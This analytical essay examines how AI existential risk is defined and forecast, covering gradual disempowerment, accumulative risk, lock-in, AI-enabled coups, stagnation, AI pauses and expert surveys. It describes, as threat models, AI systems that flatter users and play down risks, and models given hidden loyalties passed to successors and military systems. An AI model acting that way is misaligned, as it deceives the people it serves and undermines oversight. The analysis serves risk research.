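Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite AI being technically aligned is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He finds this more plausible if AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. In one version, around twenty leading AI companies compete, and people come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. It becomes respectable to let AI use resources for its own purposes, and the people who object own a shrinking share of the economy.

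Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. By one definition, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer and user want today, even if it tells people only what they like to hear. If "aligned" instead means that an AI protects people's long-term interests, it would warn them of threats to those interests, and gradual disempowerment becomes much less likely almost by definition. It also matters whom the AI serves. A government's AI might be loyal to the state as an institution and protect the state's budget and power without any person controlling it. An AI loyal to the president would avoid this problem but bring the country closer to personal rule.

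### Estimates built around one event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from a sudden, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

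Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and mass surveillance is widespread. An AI-driven cyberattack then causes blackouts on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems alone would have ended civilisation.

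Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse without recovery, the sixth test outcome, and has a trigger that a forecaster could date. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, the economy may go on growing as people lose influence over it. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little support to the idea that the damage would be permanent.

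A forecaster who considers each harm separately can miss accumulative risk altogether. Suppose society could survive severe cyberattacks, mass unemployment or a breakdown of trust, but not all three together, and each has a 10% chance of happening. Because society could survive each one alone, adding up their separate existential risks gives zero. If the three are independent, the chance of all three happening is 0.1%. If severe cyberattacks would raise the chance of mass unemployment to 50%, and the two together would raise the chance of a breakdown of trust to 50%, the chance of all three is at least 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%.

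Forecasters would also need a rule for what counts as caused by AI. If a war destroys a society that AI has weakened, they might not count that as an AI catastrophe. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that accumulative risk is harder to quantify and calls for computer simulations. Kasirzadeh finds no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, but doesn't show that the two are equally likely.

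Kasirzadeh uses Ord as an example of the decisive view because Ord describes catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". But Ord's point of no return can also come in the middle of a slow decline, so his definition can include gradual loss of control, which a forecasting question about an AI takeover would leave out.

### When losing control is a catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts even prosperous people as permanently disempowered if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This criterion doesn't measure how much value the future has lost, which depends mostly on what the AI does.

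If people keep the Solar System and AI takes the rest of the Milky Way, people have one star out of at least 100 billion. If the AI does nothing worthwhile with the others, almost all of the future's potential value is lost, even if life on Earth is pleasant. Very little is lost if the AI uses them well.

Some reasons to count comfortable disempowerment as a catastrophe don't depend on other stars. People who can't overrule an AI can't correct its mistakes, or protect themselves if it starts to treat them worse. Some would also consider self-government valuable in itself, and think even a well-kept population had lost something essential without it. But most people throughout history have had almost no influence over the direction of civilisation, and many still had lives worth living. Someone who cares mainly about how individual lives go could reasonably prefer secure AI rule to many of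 the governments people have endured.

A handover to chosen successors is easier to defend. Davidson describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to give control to aligned AI. Suppose the future has an expected value of 60 if humans stay in charge, because they might start wars or waste their opportunities. Suppose also that a handover has an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth nothing. The handover has an expected value of 80, so it improves humanity's prospects and isn't an existential catastrophe when judged in advance, though there is a 20% chance that it will count as one in hindsight.

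That calculation assumes the 80% is correct. People might believe that AI shares their values because AI-written culture has persuaded them, or they might agree to a handover only because their rivals already have. In either case, their consent would not prove that the successors are good. Delegating to AI is safer if people can revoke it, but only while they still have the knowledge and resources to manage without the AI.

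An AI ruler might also have values that are partly good. If the values of different goods add up, a future that lacks one of five equally important goods keeps 80% of its value, so it doesn't count as a catastrophe under a 50% threshold. But some goods may be worth little without others. Bostrom's rich, technically advanced future without conscious beings would keep most of its value if goods add up, but perhaps none if wealth and technology are worthless without someone to enjoy them.

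A forecaster's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI taking control depends partly on how good they expect the AI's values to be. They might give AI a 20% chance of taking permanent control, and think that in a quarter of those cases its values would be good enough to avoid losing most of the future's value. They should then report a 20% chance of disempowerment and a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from AI taking control.

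### Measuring human influence

Labour's share of national income would fall if AI replaced workers, but this wouldn't show who had gained control. The rest would still legally belong to human owners, so humans' share of income could stay at 100% even in a fully automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from both labour and capital. This measure would require statisticians to decide how much of a company's output to credit to its AI. It also wouldn't show whether one person or a billion people received the profits, or whether the owners had any say in how AI invested them.

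The share of state revenue that comes from taxing people's work shows how much a government still depends on its citizens financially, but it is a weaker guide to whether the government listens to them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens, but the more money these taxes raise, the smaller the share of revenue that comes from people's work, and the less governments will depend on that work.

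Researchers at the policy institute RAND look at decisions instead. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux explains a model that tracks how many humans and AIs belong to decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. For example, in a committee of five humans that decides by majority vote, there are ten possible groups of three that could carry a vote. If an AI replaces one member, four of those groups are still all human. After a second replacement only one is, and after a third none are, while the three AIs can carry a vote by themselves.

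RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends monitoring these coalitions over time, because no single change appears catastrophic. It also suggests that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in areas such as democratic government and the military. Counting the humans present would not reveal the loss of control in a committee of five people who always vote as their AI adviser recommends.

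For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index with four parts: what share of popular work humans create, how far humans decide what gets distributed, how much people interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-produced and AI-selected culture is. The index is a weighted average, so a gain in one part can hide a loss in another. With equal weights, the total doesn't change if the human share of creation falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the diversity score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Each jurisdiction would also choose its own weights, which would make countries hard to compare.

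Figures for how many people use AI are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of everyone using AI to write all their code. They may have lost control of their work, or they may just be getting more done. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people involved.

A more direct test is whether people can take back control. RAND suggests that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems and tested procedures for switching to them. A hospital could practise working without AI for a day, but that wouldn't show whether it could manage for a year, or whether it could still buy supplies and pay staff if every other organisation had to switch off its AI too.

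## Values or rulers made permanent with AI

A human ruler could also keep power for ever, though none has. Rulers die, and their regimes often end with them. Franco governed Spain for 36 years, and the country held free elections less than two years after his death in 1975. Soldiers may refuse to obey, as some Soviet units did when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991. Rivals can intervene, and the Khmer Rouge fell in January 1979 because Vietnam had invaded Cambodia. Even an institution that survives all this may change its values. The Catholic Church once launched a crusade against heretics in southern France, but has endorsed religious freedom since 1965.

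Advanced AI might remove each of these causes of change. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he listed this idea among the weakest parts of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* and called his own account of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) later gave a fuller account in *AGI and Lock-In*, arguing that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a wide range of values in detail, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

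A feature of the world is locked in, by their definition, once people can be much more certain about how it will turn out in the long run. The feature can still change. For example, a society bound to alternate between boom and bust for ever would have that pattern locked in.

### How AI could remove the causes of change

Values drift partly because people pass them on inaccurately, whereas a computer can copy a file without changing it. Suppose a regime stores its constitution, or the AI that interprets it, in five places, and each copy has a 1% chance of damage in a given year. If the regime compares the copies every year and restores any that disagree with the majority, it can lose the original only if at least three are damaged in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about one in 100,000 per year, and adding copies lowers it. But copying also preserves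 any mistake in the original, and it doesn't protect against someone who can alter every copy at once.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, describes how a dominant regime could enforce its constitution. The regime would train an AGI whose goal is to uphold the constitution, then either let that AGI govern or build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. The robots would also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones. As the AGIs in use learn and change, the regime could reload the original to check that they have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

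A ruler might also avoid death. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Citizens might not want to rebel, because a regime that could choose the preferences of new AIs, and perhaps of children, could create a population that sincerely supported it. Such a regime would have little need for surveillance.

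Loyal robots wouldn't stop a stronger country from invading. A regime could remove that threat by dominating the world, or by signing a treaty that AIs on both sides enforce. It might be safe from invasion without either if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill expects AI to help rulers predict most natural disasters and avoid most blunders. New inventions would remain a threat until there was nothing important left to invent, which could take a very long time. Even then, an alien civilisation might be a threat.

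### Technical and political premises

Some of these premises are technical, and they aren't equally well supported. Computers already copy data reliably, but developers can't yet give an AI a goal and be sure it will keep it. If the AI's goals turned out to differ from the regime's, putting it in charge of the police could lead to an AI takeover. The regime would also need robots to replace its soldiers.

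The other premises are political. Somebody with enough power has to want permanence and achieve it before anyone stops them. Afterwards, everyone able to dismantle the system has to leave it in place. Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen.

MacAskill thinks people would probably try to use AI to make their values or rule permanent, because rulers have so often tried to destroy rival beliefs. Mary I of England had Protestants burned, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Catholic Mass. AGI would add new motives. A ruler who expected to live indefinitely would gain personally from staying in power, and governments could defend mass surveillance as protection against homemade bioweapons. But people who write lasting rules don't always try to make them unchangeable. The framers of the US Constitution included a procedure for amending it,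 which a later generation used to abolish slavery.

A ruler could turn temporary control into permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the regime's risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10%, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten of these periods, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fall.

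### How a small group could seize power

Permanent rule by a small group is the fourth test outcome. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how such a group could take power. Davidson discussed the main risk factors on the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025).

One risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A president whose military robots obeyed him instead of the law would no longer need soldiers to go along with a coup. The head of an AI company might also give its models a hidden loyalty, which those models might build into their successors and into military systems. Exclusive access is dangerous even if the AI has no such loyalty, because a group with much better AI than everyone else could use it to design weapons or plan a takeover.

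Davidson thinks complete control by one person would require very advanced AI. The plan that uses secret loyalties more or less depends on AI doing most AI research, and many of the scenarios he studies depend on robots that can match human soldiers. If the plotters had only weaker systems and no support from someone like the president, the existing army might take power back. Today's AI could still help a government with surveillance and censorship, which could speed up a gradual slide into autocracy.

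The danger could arise and pass within four years, before voters could react. Davidson's preferred safeguard is broad limits that let people use AI for almost anything except seizing power. These limits give nobody command of the AI systems. He thinks a democracy that got through the dangerous period with such limits in place across its economy, government and army would be much more stable than any democracy today.

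In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years is "10% or something". His figure ignoring AI was "maybe around 2% or something". He gave no number for the next five years.

Davidson's 10% is for a coup in one country, and a coup might not lead to permanent rule or affect the rest of the world. Suppose half of such coups produce a regime that lasts indefinitely, half of those regimes come to dominate the world, and half of the dominant ones destroy most of the future's value. The chance of an existential catastrophe from a coup in that country would then be 1.25%. Possible coups in other countries would add to the total risk.

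Davidson thinks a dictatorship could do lasting harm even if it never spread beyond one country. If China remained a dictatorship indefinitely while the United States stayed democratic, he says, that would be "a permanent loss for the world". He also thinks ten rulers would be very bad but better than one, since they would bring different moral views and have to compromise. People disagree about whether any of these human rulers would be worse than an AI ruler.

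### Mistakes without a dictator

A mistaken moral consensus could become permanent without anyone seizing power. Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses because older scientists die and a new generation replaces them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, a society that learns to choose its descendants' moral views might stop making moral progress. People might also alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or party. If Europeans could have done this in 1700, many might have made their acceptance of slavery permanent.

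Some people expect moral mistakes to correct themselves. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. One argument for this is that as people become very rich, further spending on themselves adds less and less to their satisfaction, while spending on moral causes may keep its appeal.

For example, suppose someone who spends x units on themselves and y on moral causes gets satisfaction of ln x + 0.001y. An extra unit adds about 1/x if they spend it on themselves and 0.001 if they spend it on moral causes, so they spend only on themselves until x reaches 1,000. Someone with 1,000 units therefore spends everything on themselves, while someone with a million keeps 1,000 and spends 999,000 on moral causes.

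MacAskill and Assadi reply in *Beyond Existential Risk* that the moral causes may be misguided. For example, people might spend almost all their wealth on temples to their favourite god. If they suspected that an argument would change their minds, they could make sure they never heard it. So greater wealth could increase the harm done by a moral mistake without making anyone more likely to correct it.

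Early laws might also be hard to change, even if nobody intended them to last. MacAskill and Assadi include the first laws on digital minds among the decisions that could affect the future indefinitely. A law that gave every AI a vote might hand power to whoever could make the most copies. If AIs were conscious, a law that treated them all as property could leave most of the world's minds without protection. In either case, the people who benefited from the law could use their power to keep it.

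Space could be harder still to redistribute. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. If settlers could defend whatever they reached, a "finders keepers" rule would give nearly everything to the strongest groups at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that resources inside the solar system might determine who is strongest. They could supply about a billion times the solar energy that reaches the Earth, which might let one country or company outgrow the others without fighting them.

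The seven test outcomes don't include a mistaken moral consensus or a bad rule for dividing up outer space. Either could waste most of the future's value even if people lived freely and well.

### Whether the effects would wash out

These arguments all depend on events this century still being able to make a difference in a million years or more. The usual objection is that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" as later events swamp them. Extinction is supposed to be the exception because it is irreversible. Hutchinson (2026) takes this objection seriously in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She asks why longtermists, people who give great weight to the very distant future, have shifted some attention from extinction to concentrated power.

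A regime with a 1% chance of falling in each century illustrates the objection. Its chance of lasting a million years is 0.99^10,000, or less than one in 10^43. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to reduce the risk to about one in 14,000 per century, and nothing in history suggests that a state can do that.

MacAskill answers that history may be a poor guide. A roulette ball bounces unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot. If past regimes fell because of death, rebellion, rivals and drifting values, and AI removes those causes, the rate at which they fell is weak evidence of how long future regimes would last.

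Hutchinson accepts that AI could make effects last longer, and that her intuitions may not apply to a world with superintelligence. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI would bring a lot of new technology very quickly. She isn't sure that even space settlement would be permanent, because later, faster spacecraft might overtake the first ones. Both views could be right about different periods, if AI brings upheaval first and stability afterwards.

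The objection overstates how special extinction is. Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, points out that preventing extinction now has a massive long-term effect only if the risk later falls to a permanently low level. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average, and preventing extinction today would only delay it. People who expect the risk to fall usually think humans will spread through space, where a single disaster can't reach them all, but that distance could also protect their institutions and ideas.

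Human extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty either. Like Grilo, MacAskill expects that another species would probably replace humans and build a civilisation, but he puts the chance at just over 50% or higher, and only if most other mammals survived. If no other species built one, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the area. If both chances are 50%, the area has a 25% chance of staying empty. Preventing human extinction then has only a quarter of the long-term value it would have if nothing could replace humans, assuming the replacement would be as good as human civilisation on average.

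The wash-out objection also undermines the long-term case for preventing an AI takeover. An AI that took control would probably build its own civilisation, even if it killed everyone. Someone who thinks people can affect only whether civilisation exists, not how good it is, therefore has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that a principle based on the objection would not lead people to work on AI alignment. A longtermist who wants to keep alignment as a long-term priority has to accept that at least one event besides the end of civilisation can have lasting and predictable effects.

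MacAskill calls such effects persistent path dependence. The effects must be avoidable in the sense that they could easily not have occurred, they must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they must change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. His mechanisms give much more support to the claim that effects could last than to the claim that people could predict whether they would be good. For instance, immortality might keep a tyrant in power, but it might also keep alive people who remember what tyranny was like.

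MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall "by about a third this century", mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, and it can fall by a third without any chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal probability. The expected variance falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that events settle the outcome completely by 2100 and they otherwise change nothing. It also falls by a third if events are certain to shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in one direction or the other.

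In May 2026, MacAskill gave two more estimates in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that "prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars" at less than 1%, and the chance of an event that "meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation" at more than 50%. He said the second figure would be lower if the effect also had to be predictable, but still high enough to support his argument.

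The higher figure is not the probability of a catastrophe, because the event could improve the future and MacAskill doesn't say how large an effect has to be to count as meaningful. He and Assadi also call lock-in this century "at least as likely as extinction", but they don't say how likely it is to be bad.

### Why lock-in is hard to forecast

A forecasting question needs a date and a result that people can check, and nobody can check that a regime is permanent. Forecasters could predict whether a world government will stay in power for 50 years, but that wouldn't show it was permanent, since the Soviet Union lasted almost 70 years and then collapsed. They could instead predict whether experts in 2100 will give the regime a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years. That would measure opinion, and experts living under a dictatorship might not be free to answer honestly.

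Forecasters can more easily ask about things that might lead to lock-in, such as democracies turning authoritarian. Davidson suggests watching the gap between the best AI companies and the rest, how far AI has taken over government and military work, and how much courts and legislatures know about the most dangerous uses. All of these could get worse without leading to a permanent regime.

The date of a lock-in is also uncertain. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States might have shaped the very distant future, if the country wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions that reflect the country's liberal values. A forecaster would have to decide whether that lock-in happened in the eighteenth century or when AI began enforcing those institutions.

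People also disagree about what lock-in is. *What is lock in* collects several definitions. One covers any property of the world that will very probably persist for a very long time. Another, from Riedel, requires a single AGI with stable values to be the highest authority, so it would exclude a world permanently divided between two AI-run dictatorships, which the first definition would count as lock-in.

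Neither definition requires the result to be bad. Many people would welcome a permanent end to slavery, or a democracy that nobody could overthrow by force. Atheists and believers might disagree about whether a permanent religious state would be a catastrophe. So, as with AI rule, two forecasters could agree on the chance of lock-in and still report different risks of existential catastrophe from it.

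## Permanent stagnation and collapse without recovery

A permanent world government might forbid new technology to protect itself, which would stop civilisation from developing. Such a future would fall into Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation. Within that class he describes unrecovered collapse, in which people permanently lose much of today's economic and technical ability; a plateau, in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level; and recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and rebuilds endlessly.

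Recurrent collapse is probably the least likely of these. It needs a cause that brings down civilisation everywhere without killing everyone, and does so each time people rebuild, whatever they have learned from the ruins. A weapon that every civilisation invents at about the same stage might be such a cause. But if each round had even a 10% chance of ending the cycle, through extinction or lasting progress, the cycle would have about a 0.5% chance of continuing past 50 rounds.

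### Why a comfortable plateau might count

Bostrom estimates that descendants who settled the reachable universe could have at least 10^34 years of life, compared with the 10^18 he calculated for a billion people on Earth. On these figures, a civilisation that stayed on Earth would achieve one part in 10^16 of what was possible, which is why he counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe even if everyone lived well.

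Many people don't accept this. Nobody on the plateau has to suffer, and people who never exist can't miss the lives they might have had. Someone who compares the plateau with the past might see a billion years of peace and good health as a triumph.

The result also depends on value rising in proportion to the number of lives. If value rose with the logarithm of life-years, the plateau would keep 18/34 of the possible value, or about 53%. The loss would still be large, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe under a 50% threshold.

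MacAskill's main worry about stagnation is that civilisation could get stuck with technology good enough to make terrible weapons but not to defend against them. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% per century, 1,000 years of stagnation would carry a risk of almost 10%. People who see nothing wrong with stagnation in itself could still object to it because of this risk.

### Whether civilisation would recover

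AI could contribute to a collapse without taking control of anything. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that systems approaching AGI could help more people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war. The collapse would be permanent only if something also stopped the survivors from rebuilding.

History mostly suggests that survivors of a collapse would rebuild. The Black Death killed between a quarter and over half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and possibly a fifth of everyone alive, according to Undark's (2020) review of Ord's book, but European civilisation survived. Ord doesn't think even a severe pandemic would end civilisation today. He points out that isolated peoples have built civilisations at least seven times. Survivors of a modern collapse would have an easier start because they would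 have domesticated crops, scrap metal and books.

MacAskill uses Hiroshima as an example of resilience. Streetcars were running again three days after the atomic bomb, and the city regained its earlier population within about a decade. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, whereas survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no undamaged country to turn to.

The evidence that recovery is likely is weaker for industry than for farming and cities. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution happened once, in Britain, and spread from there. Nobody knows how likely it was, or whether it could happen again without coal near the surface.

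In the *End Notes* to his 2022 book What We Owe The Future, MacAskill put the chance of a catastrophe this century that returns the world to preindustrial technology at around 1%. He gave civilisation at least a 95% chance of recovering with today's natural resources, but less than 90% if easily accessible fossil fuels had already been used up. On these estimates, the chance of a permanent collapse of this kind is at most about 0.05% with today's resources and more than about 0.1% without the easily accessible fuels. By comparison, he gave misaligned AI about a 3% chance of taking control this century.

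These are personal judgements, and MacAskill warns that other people could reasonably hold very different views. Ord's published estimates don't help to check them, because they don't separate the risk of extinction from the risk of collapse. He puts total existential risk at about one in six over the next century and breaks this down by cause, such as nuclear war or AI.

AI could also affect recovery. Rebuilding would be harder if people had relied on AI for so long that few knew how to run a farm or a power station. Autonomous weapons might keep attacking survivors after the governments that built them were gone. On the other hand, survivors could use an AI model on a laptop to learn how to make antibiotics, as long as they had electricity.

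### How long stagnation could last

MacAskill thinks slow growth is much more likely than collapse. In 2022 he gave a 35% chance that economic growth this century would slow towards stagnation, 30% that it would speed up, 25% that it would continue at roughly the recent rate, and 10% that a catastrophe would kill billions.

His case for stagnation depends on progress requiring more and more research. Research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, but productivity growth has not sped up, which suggests that new ideas have become harder to find. Growth has continued because the number of researchers kept rising, but that number will eventually fall if populations shrink.

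AI that could do research would remove this limit. Someone who thinks such AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and would prevent stagnation can't consistently put the chance of stagnation above 20%. The 35% estimate is therefore no more reliable than MacAskill's 2022 view of how soon such AI would arrive, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

Permanent stagnation is much less likely than slow growth this century. In an example from MacAskill, stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting 200 years and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000, and the small chance of a very long stagnation raises the expected length to 1,180 years. But civilisation starts developing again in both cases, so neither is a permanent loss. A permanent plateau that began by 2100 would probably keep life from ever spreading to the stars, and MacAskill puts the chance of any event that would do this below 1%.

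According to a review in The Philosopher, MacAskill's main historical example of stagnation is the Islamic Golden Age. Science flourished in the Islamic world for centuries and later declined. European scholars had meanwhile translated many of the Arabic works and built on them, so the example shows that progress can stop in one region while it continues elsewhere. A permanent plateau would have to include every region. Humans lived for most of their 300,000 years with very little technical change, but that period eventually ended.

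### Whether a pause on AI could become permanent

A ban on advanced AI might produce a plateau if nobody ever lifted it. How long the ban lasts matters less than whether people can still end it. If they lifted it after 200 years and then built AI safely, they would have lost very little of a future that could last billions of years. A five-year ban could do more damage if the body that enforced it became impossible to overrule. Even a permanent ban would cause stagnation only if people couldn't get far without advanced AI. They might still cure diseases and settle other planets, but more slowly.

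Bostrom lists an AI pause that never ends among more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. A short moratorium could become what he calls a "de facto permaban", or governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares them to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. The pause could also continue indefinitely if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

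The risk that a pause in AI development becomes permanent depends on who pauses. If a leading company stops to make its AI safer, the pause ends when competitors catch up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Bostrom thinks a strictly enforced worldwide ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere. Japan's rulers severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853. If every country had done the same, no foreign warships would have come to end the policy.

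Supporters of a pause can reply that people would lift a ban once they agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an open-ended global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Bans are also hard to maintain when breaking them could bring wealth and military power. Bostrom also worries about cheating and secret programmes, which would make a permanent ban less likely. But if ending a ban required worldwide agreement, a few governments could keep it in place for a very long time by refusing.

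Whether fear of stagnation is a good reason not to pause depends on how much weight we give future generations. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of humanity's potential out of reach, because distant galaxies are receding. A 50-year pause would therefore lose only about one part in 100 million.

Suppose a pause in AI development would cut the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but would make the future worthless if it became permanent. Without the pause, the future has an expected value of 80 out of 100. With it, the expected value is 90 multiplied by the chance that people eventually lift the pause. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 11%. If people could still have a good future under a permanent pause, it would be worthwhile at higher chances too.

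Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only the interests of people alive today, so it doesn't make this comparison. He assumes that they will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it is built and doesn't kill them. Building it immediately then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. On these assumptions, a 50-year pause is nearly as bad for most people as a permanent ban, since about 71% of those alive today would die before the pause ended.

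A shorter pause can still be worthwhile for them. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, people compare the risk of dying while they wait with the benefit of safer AI. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk that AI kills everyone, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%.

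Bostrom uses "doom" in this paper to mean human extinction, although his definition of existential risk is much wider. An AI takeover that everyone survived would not count as doom. He acknowledges that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could therefore be even higher than his figures suggest.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* alarmed some people who had learned about existential risk from him. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the paper's conclusions reckless and objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the preface to the forum version of the paper, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk as well, but set this aside for later work that "might never get done".

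Including future generations makes a temporary delay look much less harmful, which supports Haggstrom, but it makes a permanent ban look much worse. Requiring majority consent would not remove the danger of a permanent ban, because a majority might never agree. Bostrom himself showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. His disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore partly about whom to count and partly about how likely a temporary ban is to become permanent.

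### Why AI risk estimates rarely include stagnation

Stagnation may have no obvious beginning for a forecaster to describe, unlike an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. Growth could fall from 2% a year to 1%, and then to almost nothing, without any event that people would recognise as the end of progress.

Many forecasts also stop at 2100, which is too early to tell a permanent plateau from a temporary one. Collapse is easier to measure, but forecasters still have to choose how many deaths or how much economic damage would count as a collapse, and how long to wait for a recovery.

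There is also no agreed baseline for judging stagnation. If growth fell to 0.5% a year for a century, people would be about 65% richer than when they started but 77% poorer than if growth had stayed at 2%. One person might call that slow progress and another stagnation. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving includes "a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of global standards of living" in a broad description of catastrophic outcomes, while Bostrom requires the loss to be permanent.

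It is also unclear whether stagnation caused by a ban on AI belongs in an estimate of AI risk, since the harm would come from people refusing to build AI. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, then learns that governments will successfully ban it forever. The estimate of AI risk falls to about zero. But if the ban also prevents humanity from ever developing much further, the probability of an existential catastrophe, by Bostrom's definition, rises to almost 100%.

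## How expert surveys word the question

The best-known surveys of AI researchers cover only harm that AI causes, so a permanent ban on AI that kept humanity from developing further would not count as a catastrophe. Whether the surveys cover a comfortable life under AI rule depends on how each respondent interprets "disempowerment". Published medians range from 5% to roughly 50%, partly because both the questions and the respondents differ.

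### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which was sent to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, compared with 738 responses in 2022.

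Nearly all respondents estimated the chance of a disastrous outcome twice. For the first estimate, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist, and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Respondents later estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", each answering one of three versions of the question. About half estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause this. A quarter estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it, and the rest estimated the chance that AI advances would cause it within 100 years.

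| Outcome and cause | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | 2023 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | 2,704 |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

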